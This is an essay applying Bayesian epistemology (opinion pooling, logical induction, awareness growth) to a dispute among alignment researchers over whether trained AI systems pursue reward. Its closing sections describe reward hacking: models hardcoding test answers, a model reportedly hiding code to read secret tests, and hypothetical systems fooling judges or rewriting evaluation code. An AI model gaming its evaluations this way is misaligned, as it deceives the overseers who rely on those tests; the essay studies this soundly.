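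Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine that you are 40% confident that a candidate will win, and then read a columnist who gives her 80%. Averaging moves you to 60%, and Upco moves you to 73%. You also adjust related beliefs, such as how likely her party is to win a majority. Later you read another columnist's forecast for a different seat and do the same. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting four conditions, only Upco always leaves you with the same beliefs whichever column you read first. The rule must treat the two people alike, stay at 50% when both are at 50%, give a higher result the higher you start when the other person is at 50%, and never jump suddenly as either person's confidence changes gradually.

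The first condition limits the proof's use to a researcher, because she and her colleague have often read different amounts on the question. Pettigrew and Weisberg also accept that the order in which you consult people sometimes ought to matter. For example, a pundit who is insulted that you consulted a rival first may give you a wilder opinion.

### Colleagues who share a teacher, a forum or a source

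Suppose the researcher whose credence is 0.2 hears the claim about reward from five colleagues, each of whom would be three times as likely to assert it if it were true as if it were false. If they reached their views independently, her odds should rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, which brings her credence to 0.98. If all five are repeating what one teacher told them, they count as one opinion, and her credence should be 0.43. If their views are partly connected and together worth three independent ones, it should be 0.87.

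Easwaran and colleagues suggest handling such cases with exponents. The researcher would raise each of the five colleagues' likelihood ratios to the power 3/5 before multiplying. They apply the same idea to two people at 0.6 who compare notes and both move to 0.69. A third person, at 0.8, then hears from both. If she multiplies without adjusting, she reaches 0.95, as though she had heard from four people at 0.6. If she first raises each of their ratios to the power 1/2, she reaches the correct answer, 0.9. They leave open whether any simple formula works for dependence in general. Weatherson (2024) similarly argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that how to respond to two experts depends on what you believe about the relation between them.

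A researcher can often do better by asking how much a second opinion adds to the first. After one colleague asserts a claim, she gives it a probability of 0.43. She then asks another colleague, who had the same teacher as the first and reads the same forum. Given the first colleague's opinion, she expects the second to agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. His agreement raises her probability only to 0.49, whereas an independent colleague's would have raised it to 0.69.

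But if he disagrees with the first colleague, she should go back to 0.2, since his dissent is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The same dissent from the independent colleague would have left her at 0.27. When someone disagrees with his own school, he has probably noticed something that outweighed the influence of his teacher and friends. This makes his dissent more informative than an outsider's, unless he has fallen out with the school for other reasons.

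In the 2022 exchange, Cotra's reasons for her 50% were roughly the same as Christiano's, so someone who had already heard from Christiano should have changed their view only slightly after hearing from Cotra.

How much a large group's verdict should move a researcher depends mostly on whether its members judged independently. If each juror is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a unanimous verdict from ten jurors is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues note that people often find this counterintuitive. They may sensibly doubt that 2,010 people could have made up their minds separately.

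### Groups that learned something and groups that started out different

When a whole group holds an unusual view, how far an outsider should move towards it depends heavily on how the group came to hold it. Suppose most researchers have a credence of 0.2 that AI systems will come to pursue reward, while everyone at one laboratory has a credence of 0.6. If the people there also held 0.2 until they spent two years studying the question, they have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, and an outsider at 0.2 who trusts their judgement should move to 0.6. If the laboratory instead hired people who already held 0.6, and they have learned nothing relevant since, their view gives her no new evidence and she can stay at 0.2. If she thinks these two histories are equally likely, she should move to 0.4.

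Someone who has followed the laboratory for years may know which history is true. She can then agree with a small group against most of her field without assuming that she or the group reasons better than everyone else, because she has information the others lack. Her familiarity can also give her reason to trust the group less than a stranger would, for example if she has noticed that the view spread by attracting people who already held it and seldom by persuading others.

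She also needs to explain why other researchers have not moved toward the laboratory's view. Their not having read its arguments is not a sufficient explanation, since they could have deferred to the laboratory without reading them. If they know what the laboratory thinks and remain at 0.2, they apparently doubt that it has learned much, and their doubt is evidence against its view. She can discount this evidence if she knows about two years of work that they haven't heard of, but not if they know about it and are unimpressed.

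A group's starting point can still deserve some credit if it has a good track record. For example, people who started out open to strange technological possibilities may have repeatedly been right about ones that others dismissed. A researcher would have to check that she is not remembering only the successes.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain assumptions, two people cannot knowingly disagree. If they start with the same prior probabilities, both update by Bayes' rule, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

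The two people need not have the same evidence or tell each other what it is. If her credence is 0.7 and his is 0.2, and he barely moves after hearing hers, she learns that his evidence is strong enough to withstand hers, and lowers her credence. He then learns something from how far she moved. If a gap remained after they had finished exchanging credences, different evidence alone could not explain it.

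The assumptions fail in a dispute like the one about reward. The researchers may have started with different views of how much a learning system resembles a human being. Their credences were not common knowledge, because Ngo and Christiano were at first discussing different claims. Bayesian methods also assume logical infallibility, as Wilson notes, but researchers reason imperfectly and can surprise each other with an argument.

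The theorem allows the researcher and her colleague to disagree, but a long-standing, open disagreement cannot be explained only by his not having seen her evidence. If they were ideal reasoners with the same priors, hearing her credence would have been enough to move him. Either at least one of them is reasoning badly or they have different priors, and the theorem does not show which.

### Whether an argument screens off a verdict

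Once the researcher understands an argument, she may no longer need to care who accepts it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. When it is running, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery, so if you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. But if you already know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night makes no difference. The sprinkler screens off the night. Yudkowsky thinks arguments are related to experts in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts, so

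P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent made equally good technical cases for two surprising claims about rocks, a listener who could follow both should favor the geologist's claim only slightly, if at all.

Yudkowsky accepts that this is never entirely true in practice. An expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging the strength of a step in an argument may take thirty years of experience. The economist Robin Hanson commented that people seldom give their full case, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually err by trusting authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves.

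Hanson's point explains why the researcher in the first example ended at 0.27 rather than 0.2 after hearing a poor argument. She allowed that her colleague might have better reasons than the ones he gave. If she had been certain that she had heard all his reasons and that they were worthless, his assertion would no longer have been evidence, and she should have gone back to 0.2.

Some people interested in alignment draw a stronger conclusion from screening off. They hold that a researcher who has built a detailed model of a problem, with parts she can inspect and test, should ideally be moved "not at all" by the bare fact that other researchers disagree. An outsider who sees two equally qualified people disagree cannot tell whose model is better, but on this view the researcher can, because she can see that hers captures part of the problem.

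The equation does not support this, because an argument screens off an opinion only if the opinion rests on that argument. The researcher knows her own reasoning, but her colleague's 0.2 may rest on something she has never considered.

She may also have misjudged her own model. Suppose she is 90% sure that it is sound. If it is, the claim about reward has a probability of 0.75, and if it is not, the probability is 0.25. Her credence is therefore

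0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

Now a colleague studies the model and still disagrees with her. She thinks he would do this 20% of the time if the model were sound and 80% of the time if it were faulty. The chance that it is faulty therefore rises from 10% to about 31%, and her credence falls to about 0.6, even if she hears none of his reasons. She could reasonably ignore his disagreement if she were certain that the model is sound, but then her credence would have been 0.75 from the start. She could also ignore it if she thought he was equally likely to disagree whether the model was sound or faulty. That is roughly true if he has never looked at her model, though she should still allow for any separate argument he has.

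A model can seem complete to the person who built it because she has not thought of the objections. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of fast take-off, the idea that AI will pass very quickly from modest to vastly superhuman abilities. The post argues that high confidence in this idea would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because its advocates had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slower take-off. When other people later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to the slower view. The post does not claim that fast take-off has been refuted, and it may still turn out to be right. But someone who was nearly certain of it then would have had trouble noticing the unaddressed arguments by inspecting her own model.

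A researcher has more reason to stay confident in her model after a colleague rejects it if she can check it against something other than her own judgement. Yudkowsky found a small mistake in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a far more experienced authority on probability, and was right to trust the algebra over Jaynes because anyone could redo it. In 2022 there was no comparable check for a model of what AI systems come to want, so a researcher who learned that an able colleague had studied her model and rejected it had good reason to become less confident.

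## When the disagreement is about reasoning, not data

A colleague's verdict is a new fact, and a researcher can apply Bayes' rule to it. But his argument may only show her what follows from facts she already accepts, and standard probability theory assumes that she has already taken those consequences into account.

### Why an argument should move nobody

Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. It comes from the rule that if A implies B, your credence in B must be at least as high as your credence in A, because B is true whenever A is. Anyone certain of some axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved.

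*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then like any mathematical truth it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent person must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, she must be just as sure that it is false. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly put the chance at 10%, which is incoherent either way.

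Under the rule, arguments that give only some support cannot change a coherent researcher's mind either. If she knows that people care about many things besides reward, she already has a likelihood ratio for that fact, so Turner could not change her mind by explaining why it matters. In practice his explanation might well change her mind, and few people would call that irrational.

Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) restricts the norm of deferring to one's later credences to empirical propositions. He says only that the formal sciences are "not amenable to the present methods", but one obvious obstacle is logical omniscience. He assumes credences that obey the axioms of probability, and a person with such credences has nothing left to learn in mathematics. The norm could still apply to the dispute about reward, since what AI systems will pursue is an empirical question.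 But the researcher expects to change her mind about it by following a line of reasoning, and the axioms don't allow for that kind of change.

She can still forecast whether the reasoning will persuade her, because that is a fact about her and her colleague. The bettor who bought a ticket from her relied only on her forecast, so his scheme works just as well if the explanation contains no data. She therefore still has reason to match her present credence to the average of the credences she expects to have later. But she lacks an account of how a reasonable person could move from 0.2 to 0.6 after hearing an argument, with no new evidence.

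### Credences that change through thinking

The mathematician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and, as Garrabrant and colleagues recount, proposed a weaker form of coherence for people with limited reasoning ability. He later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a person thinks even if she learns nothing new about the world. In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, but a player's credence that White can do so may reasonably rise and fall as she works through the moves.

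In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested a "slightly more realistic" theory that relaxes the rule about implication, so that your credence in B has to be at least as high as your credence in A only once you know that A implies B. A researcher may then have a credence of 0.2 in a claim until a colleague shows her that it follows from something she believes. The relaxed rule allows her to be persuaded, but it gives her no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.02 or 0.9 before then.

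Hacking also wanted a weaker betting test, as did Ellery Eells in 1990. The classic test counts credences as irrational if they are open to a Dutch book. But anyone who has computed the digit of π can take money without risk from a person who gives the correct value a 10% chance, so the test counts everyone who doesn't know some piece of mathematics as irrational. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, keep the test but limit how much computation the bookmaker can do.

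### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats credences as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price on a given day is the reasoner's credence that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes what it has proved. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

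Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too far along to compute in time. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, so it gains 20 cents a share on average. By limiting its unsettled shares, it can do this forever at bounded risk. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, even though no trader knows any of the digits.

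Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into one big trader, giving each a budget and less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices that limit the big trader's gain that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary smoothly with the price. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so the big trader's total gain never reaches $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader could too, so none can.

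A logical inductor can learn to believe statements long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy working with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often made mathematical claims without proofs. After Hardy has checked enough of the claims, he begins to trust the rest, even those whose proofs are far beyond him. A researcher can likewise begin to trust the puzzling remarks of a colleague who has repeatedly turned out to be right.

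### Trusting what one will think later

A similar result to the averaging theorem holds for learning by thinking. In the long run, the price a logical inductor assigns to a statement today approximately equals the price it expects to assign on any later day it can specify. If today's prices were predictably too low, a trader could buy now and sell later, much as the bettor did with the researcher's ticket.

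A reasoner's current credence can equal her expected future credence without her having reason to trust her future judgment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who has a credence of 0.5 in some statement and is sure that tomorrow she will work out whether it is true and then believe the opposite. Her credence will fall to 0 if the statement is true and rise to 1 if it is false. Her expected future credence is therefore 0.5, the same as today, but she would be irrational to rely on tomorrow's credence.

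"Logical Induction" therefore proves a stronger result. If a logical inductor is asked how likely a statement is, given that it will later assign the statement a probability above 95%, its answer will in the long run be at least about 95%. This holds even for statements it currently thinks unlikely. The result needs one qualification because of paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true only if the reasoner's credence in it tomorrow is below 0.5. A reasoner who learns that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5 or more should conclude at once that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids this problem by slightly blurring the reasoner's information about its later probabilities.

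So a thinker with limited powers can expect to change her mind by reasoning alone, trust the result, and still have no predictable bias in her present credences. This answers the objection that if argument alone can change someone's mind, she must have been careless before. It helps much less in deciding whether the researcher should trust the 0.6 she may reach next week.

All these guarantees concern long sequences of statements and hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that even for a logical inductor's credences about its own credences, "it's hard to say" whether it will have learned the relevant pattern for any particular statement and day. If someone replaced its credences on the first thousand days with arbitrary numbers, it would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. No program can work out in general how long the inductor will take to become nearly certain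 of a given theorem, because the answer could be used to decide which statements have proofs, which no program can do.

The reward dispute also differs from Hardy's position because Hardy could check many of Ramanujan's claims, while a researcher has seldom been able to check a claim about the motives of future AI systems. She would have to decide which past arguments are similar enough to count. She also wants to concentrate on one question, and there is no obvious way to make a logical inductor do that.

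### Concepts she does not yet have

A logical inductor begins with a language in which it can write every sentence it will ever consider, but people do not. Astronomers knew that Newton's theory did not fully account for Mercury's orbit, and when Einstein's theory did, scientists counted the old observations strongly in its favour. An ideal Bayesian would have had Einstein's theory among her hypotheses all along and counted the observations in its favour as soon as they came in, but astronomers could not do this until Einstein thought of the theory.

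Awareness growth is coming to grasp a possibility to which you previously could not have assigned any credence. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of ideas she would have had after an hour's thought, as well as ideas nobody has had.

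Turner's idea that reward is a tool that shapes a system's cognition, somewhat as a chisel shapes stone, could be one such missing concept. Suppose a researcher has thought of only two results of training, and gives a probability of 0.7 to the system wanting reward and 0.3 to it wanting what its developers intended. Turner's idea suggests a third result, in which the system has a mix of habits and aims that reward happened to strengthen. What should happen to the 0.7 she gave to the system wanting reward?

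The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, and the philosopher Richard Bradley, have proposed that she keep the ratios between her old credences. If she gives the new possibility 0.4, the other two share the remaining 0.6 in the ratio 7:3, which puts them at 0.42 and 0.18. But suppose she had described the second possibility as "the system does not want reward", which would also be true if the system were a jumble of habits. If she keeps the ratio between wanting reward and not wanting it, the 0.7 stays the same, and the new possibility's probability must come out of the 0.3. Before she encountered the new possibility, the two descriptions seemed equivalent to her.

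Anna Mahtani published counterexamples of this form in 2021. In one of them, you believe that the tails side of a coin always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and the lion a credence of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that some of these coins have a different picture on that side. Your credence in tails should stay at 0.5 and your credence in the lion should fall, so you cannot keep both of their ratios to heads the same. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) concludes that people need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before they can have a rule for spreading credence over it.

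In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require keeping the old ratios. The reward case suggests why. The researcher may have settled on 7:3 because training strengthens whatever gets reward, which she took to mean that it strengthens the wish for reward. If she sees from Turner's idea that this inference is weak, that undermines her reason for the 7 but not for the 3. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew observes that philosophers have a well-developed account of learning from evidence, supported by many arguments, but no satisfactory account of this kind of change.

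Their disagreement affects what she should believe before she hears the idea. If a new concept only subdivides possibilities she already recognises, and never changes their relative credences, then expecting to acquire one gives her no reason to change her credences now. If it can change them, she may have a reason, but she cannot assign a credence to an idea she cannot think of, or work out how it would affect her other credences. Steele and Stefánsson point out that awareness growth always takes a person by surprise, yet people seem to learn in which situations to expect it. They think that someone who expects her awareness to grow can still plan rationally for outcomes she can't yet describe in detail.

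A researcher might assign a credence to "there is something relevant that I have not thought of". Philosophers call this a catch-all, and many consider it defective, often because nobody can say how probable an observation would be if some unspecified hypothesis were true. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. The researcher can set much of this dispute aside, because she needs to know only how often unknown ideas turn up and how they tend to change her conclusions, not what any one of them predicts.

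### Evidence she knows about but has not seen

Usually she knows more than that something might be missing. She knows that her colleague has an argument and that she hasn't read it. Ballantyne's example of the hundreds of unread economics articles belongs to a general argument that knowing of evidence you do not possess can make it irrational to keep a belief. He uses the term "defeater" for a consideration that takes away your justification for a belief, and one version of his argument runs as follows:

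1. If you have reason to think that you have very likely missed a defeater for a belief, you thereby have a defeater for it, unless something else cancels this one.
2. You do have reason to think that you have very likely missed one.
3. Nothing cancels it.

Therefore you should no longer hold the belief.

The first premise resembles the averaging theorem, since a researcher who expects to give up a belief should be less sure of it now. But a good objection she has missed may have an answer she has also missed, so she can't infer from the objection's existence alone what she would end up believing.

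The second premise is the weakest. Hardly anyone has read more than a tiny part of the research on smoking and lung disease, but it would be silly to infer that the rest probably overturns the link. People have seen only a small part of the evidence on almost every question, so that fact alone cannot show which of their beliefs are likely to be wrong. The premise becomes much more plausible if a competent person has examined the unread evidence and thinks it refutes you. A reader convinced by Turner's essay has more reason for doubt after learning that Christiano has written a reply than after learning only that the literature on reinforcement learning is enormous. Even so, a reply by an able critic does not make a defeater very likely, because able critics are often wrong.

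The third premise depends on what else she knows. She might already have heard a fair summary of the argument, or have checked many similar objections from the same colleague and found that they rested on a misunderstanding. Either would reduce or remove the threat.

Ballantyne also argues that doubts about whether your evidence is a fair sample can undermine a belief. A sample is fair, in his sense, if every possible selection of that size was equally likely to reach you, and evidence almost never meets that standard. But a researcher who read twelve randomly chosen papers on reward would probably learn less than one who read twelve recommended by specialists on both sides. A researcher should worry if all her recommendations came from one side.

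Some defenders of such arguments appeal to cases that Gilbert Harman described in 1973. In the best known, a woman reads a true newspaper report of an assassination but misses the false denials that everyone around her has seen. According to Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Harman thought that such evidence could deprive a person of knowledge, but would have denied that it also takes away her justification. This is a fair point about Harman's cases, but the woman does not know that the denials exist. The researcher knows that her colleague's argument exists and roughly what he concludes from it, so it can affect what she should believe as well as what she knows.

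### A credence for what is missing

Ballantyne's argument is about whether to keep a belief, whereas the researcher has to choose a number. Suppose her credence that AI systems will come to pursue reward would be 0.2 if she were sure that she had missed nothing important. A colleague thinks the claim likely, for reasons she hasn't heard. She sees a 40% chance that he has noticed a consideration she lacks, and if he has, she thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true. Her credence now should be

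0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32

She does not need to know what the missing consideration is, but she does need some idea of whether it supports the claim or counts against it, and she can infer that from her colleague's verdict. If she expected a missing consideration to leave the claim's probability at 0.2 on average, even a high chance that she had missed one would not change her estimate.

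If her credence is 0.32, discovering that she has missed nothing is evidence against the claim. For example, her colleague might send her the headings of his argument, and she might recognise all of them. She thinks this was 30% likely if he has something new and 90% likely if he doesn't. The chance that she is missing something falls from 40% to about 18%, and if she learns nothing else from the headings, her credence falls to about 0.25. It doesn't return to 0.2 because he could still have a new idea under a heading she recognises.

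She should make this adjustment only once, because the 40% and the 0.5 should already allow for everything she might have missed. If she kept averaging the result with 0.5 in case she had still overlooked something, her credence would rise from 0.32 to about 0.39, then 0.44, and eventually 0.5. She would reach 0.5 on every question where she used those figures, whatever her evidence.

The 40% can come partly from the disagreement itself. Suppose that before she learned her colleague's view, she thought there was a 25% chance she had missed something important. Suppose also that he was twice as likely to disagree with her if she had missed something than if she hadn't. Her odds then go from 1:3 to 2:3, which is 40%. But if she has already raised her credence because of his verdict, as she would for a colleague who is usually right, she should not also add the full catch-all adjustment. His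 verdict is evidence largely because he may have seen something she hasn't, so she would be counting that possibility twice.

A researcher may also learn something from how much her recent ideas have changed her mind. *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a forum post, suggests that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. If so, each new consideration should affect her conclusion less, until the chance that the next one will reverse it is small enough to ignore. A researcher whose last few ideas each moved her credence by 0.01 would then have less reason to expect a reversal than one whose latest idea moved it by 0.2. But as the post acknowledges, people think first of what they judge to be important, and they may judge wrongly. Someone who has always thought of reward as the thing a system is trying to get might refine that picture for years, changing their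 mind less each time, and still change it a great deal when they encounter Turner's idea.

A record of past disputes is probably the best source for both figures. She could list the times she rejected a claim about as firmly as this one and later heard a colleague's full case. The fraction of those times that the colleague raised something new to her is an estimate of the chance of a missing consideration. For the 0.5, she can check how often the claim proved true when the colleague did raise something new. Where nobody yet knows, she can use her credence after hearing the replies, which assumes that she judged the arguments well.

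Few researchers have kept such a list, and a short one gives only rough estimates. If she can recall ten disputes and her colleague had something new in four of them, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 20% and 60%. With the other figures unchanged, her credence could be between 0.26 and 0.38.

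## What the reward dispute is about, and what later evidence shows

Before a researcher estimates what she may be missing, she should check that she and her colleague disagree about the same claim. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to do this in *Verbal disputes* (2011), where a dispute is verbal, roughly, if the two sides would agree once they agreed on what a certain word means. People who agree on what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is one, but they could agree on what "killed" means and still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

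To find out which kind of dispute they have, the two sides can stop using the contested word and look for something they still disagree about. If they find nothing, they were arguing only about the word. If the word has several uses, they can number each use. For example, two people arguing about free will might agree that we have freedom₁, the ability to do what we want, but disagree about whether we have freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of our choices.

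### Banning the word "reward"

Turner applied part of this test in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought the word "reward" misleadingly suggested pleasure, so he replaced it with "cognition-updater" and asked why an AI system would seize a button that updates its cognition. The phrase "optimization target" is ambiguous too. One reader complained that the title implies there is only one such target, when the training algorithm and the trained policy could each have one.

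Turner later described a disagreement that may have come from this ambiguity. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop, and Turner took one of his slides to mean that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward. Turner objected during questions. By his account, Bengio was incredulous and also disagreed with the essay when Turner sent it to him. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant that training searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, while Turner was denying that the policy itself tries to get reward.

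Turner was fairly sure this was wrong, because Bengio had been talking about how trained policies behave outside their training data and had cited Cohen's paper on the next slide. Turner said Bengio later seemed to back down, though in a way that didn't match the slides. This is only Turner's account. But someone might have cleared up the confusion on the spot by avoiding the word "reward" and asking whether the trained system would leave its task undone if that raised its score.

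Without the contested words, at least three claims remain:

- **Selection:** training changes a system so that it behaves in ways that score highly.
- **Pursuit:** the trained system chooses actions because they will score highly.
- **Specification:** developers must write a scoring rule that fully captures what they want.

Hardly anyone disputed that training selects for high scores. Turner accepted this, but pointed out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high score. If a system scores only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. So selection alone does not show what the system has learned to pursue.

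### The case against pursuit

Turner's argument starts from how training uses the score. In REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992 on which several later ones build, each update has roughly this form:

change in the policy = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The reward only scales the change, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent the reward or to want it.

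How the system was already making its decisions determines what the update strengthens. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, it was probably processing information about trash, so training strengthens its ways of recognising and moving trash. Turner thought a system would most directly come to pursue reward if it was already acting on thoughts about reward. He saw no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than to expect a robot working in a blue room to think about making the wall blue.

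By the time the robot learns that a button produces its reward, it already cares about trash. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and to care less about trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people who avoid addictive drugs reason in a similar way. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but he argued that they don't apply here because an agent in the real world that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

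A note Turner added in 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Critics questioned him about systems that plan, and one cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which searches through possible sequences of moves. With enough search, it will give up pieces to make a win more certain, because it is rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength doesn't come from searching directly on the reward.

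A participant in the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* argued that even REINFORCE can produce a network that plans. Suppose the better of two options occasionally changes. Training may produce a network that estimates how likely a change is and switches after five failures, because by then switching has the higher expected reward. Such a network pursues reward, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

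Christiano's main objection was that reward and task completion differ during training. An agent that has explored only part of its environment might learn to care about the task and not the reward, but he thought this plausible only if the reward tracked the task perfectly in practice.

### Whether reward is hard to learn

Ngo doubted that a system would easily learn to want something it does not observe while it works. He compared reward to genes, and thought evolution could more easily make people care about their children than about their genes. Christiano answered that people did not understand genes while they were evolving, but an AI system will obviously understand reward while developers train it. He suggested comparing the wish to have children with the wish to leave a legacy, which people have even though they never observe their own legacy.

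Ngo also gave examples of systems that would want reward without seeking lasting power. One that wanted the highest proportion of the available reward might rewrite its training so that it lasted only one step, then score perfectly and stop. Another might rewrite the code that evaluates it and then stop. Christiano replied that the system takes control of something in every such example. If developers trained that behaviour away, they might be left with a system that takes power and keeps it.

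In his most detailed argument, a system does the task, people think it did the task, it gets a high reward, and training strengthens what it did. Human judgement is imperfect, so training will include many cases where people wrongly think a task was done well. In those cases, a system that cares only about the task will score lower than one that cares about people's judgements. Ngo's view therefore requires training not to find a policy that scores higher and does not look very complicated.

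Christiano conceded that training might not find such a policy before AI systems have overtaken people at alignment research. He also conceded that a system that pursues reward might score little better than one with a mixture of useful habits.

Cotra found the idea of a system wanting reward less strange than Ngo did. She could easily imagine a system estimating how much reward an episode would get if developers chose it for training. She also expected developers to continue training systems while people used them, so the concept of reward would still apply after release.

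Ngo thought that he and Cotra might differ mainly over how much pressure it takes to teach a system an abstract goal instead of a concrete one. He had in mind a period when many simpler changes would also raise the score, so how easy a goal is to learn would matter a great deal. This disagreement would remain even if they stopped using the word "reward", and experiments can at least partly test it.

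### How much the human analogy is worth

Christiano also put an upper limit on what the human analogy could be worth to Turner. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that people would care about so much besides reward even if reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care about reward. The probability on the other hypothesis cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio in Turner's favour is at most

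1/0.8 = 1.25

Christiano's comment attaches the 80% to the hypothesis that such agents don't usually care about reward. This is apparently a mistake, because the likelihood ratio is limited to 1.25 in Turner's favour only if the 80% belongs to the hypothesis that they do. Under that limit, someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that such agents usually care about reward should go no lower than about 0.44. Christiano thought the true ratio was smaller still, whereas Turner's estimate of 0.2, in place of 0.8, allows a ratio of up to 5.

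Most of the disagreement comes from Christiano's view that evolution would favour creatures that care about the outside world. In reply, Turner imagined an ancestor who cared only about how good it felt to eat or to see his son born. The surest way to get those feelings would still be to eat and to raise the son, so Turner could not see why the ancestor would leave fewer descendants.

Turner thought such a man would probably not die for his children, and guessed that this might be one bit of evidence, a factor of two, against his point. If it halved his ratio to 2.5, a credence of 0.5 would fall to about 0.29 instead of 0.17.

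### Whether the scoring rule must capture everything

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, from December 2022, Turner argued against the specification claim. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing it would be desirable. Inner alignment is the problem of training a model that does optimize it. Turner quotes an interview in which Christiano describes a corresponding two-step plan of developing an objective that captures what people want, then building a system that has adopted it.

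Suppose developers who want diamonds train a system to choose the plans that a very intelligent judge expects to produce the most diamonds. If the training works perfectly, the system aims for a high estimate from the judge, not for diamonds, so it will choose a plan that fools the judge over an honest plan with a lower estimate. Turner was 95% confident that such plans would exist, because there are so many possible plans and a very capable system would be searching them. The developers would be building a system that looks for the judge's errors and a judge that has to withstand that search, so two parts of their design would work against each other.

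Turner also points out that researchers have failed to write a safe objective of this kind even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. He takes these failures as evidence against the method, though many people would conclude from them that alignment is hard. He again compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. He argues that developers should ask what a given reward will teach the system, because a reward that poorly describes what they want may still teach it something good.

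Ngo thought this went too far, because better reward functions are a very good way to move a system towards the thinking developers want, and developers have few other ways to do it. Turner asked how anyone could tell that a reward function was better without knowing what it would teach.

Some people also disagreed about whether anybody held the view he was attacking. A co-author of the 2019 paper that introduced inner and outer alignment replied that the paper had already said explicitly that nobody knew how to make a system optimize a given reward. Christiano was describing one strategy in the interview, and its first step required only that the objective capture what people want "well enough to be getting on with".

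How much a researcher worries about flaws in the scoring rule should depend on how likely she thinks the system is to pursue high scores. If it will search for high scores wherever it can find them, any flaw is dangerous. If it mostly keeps the habits and aims that training happened to strengthen, a flaw matters only if the system exploits it during training.

### Reward hacking and Turner's reply

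By 2025, language models often scored well in ways their developers had not intended, such as by writing a test's expected answers into a program that was supposed to compute them. People call this reward hacking, and some asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He answered in December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

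Turner traced the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores highly. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner argued that nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming. These cases are evidence that training selects for behavior that scores highly, but a system can learn to cheat on tests without wanting a high score.

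Later cases are more elaborate. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model was clearly targeting the evaluation, but this behaviour alone does not show whether it wanted the score or had learned that passing the tests was the job.

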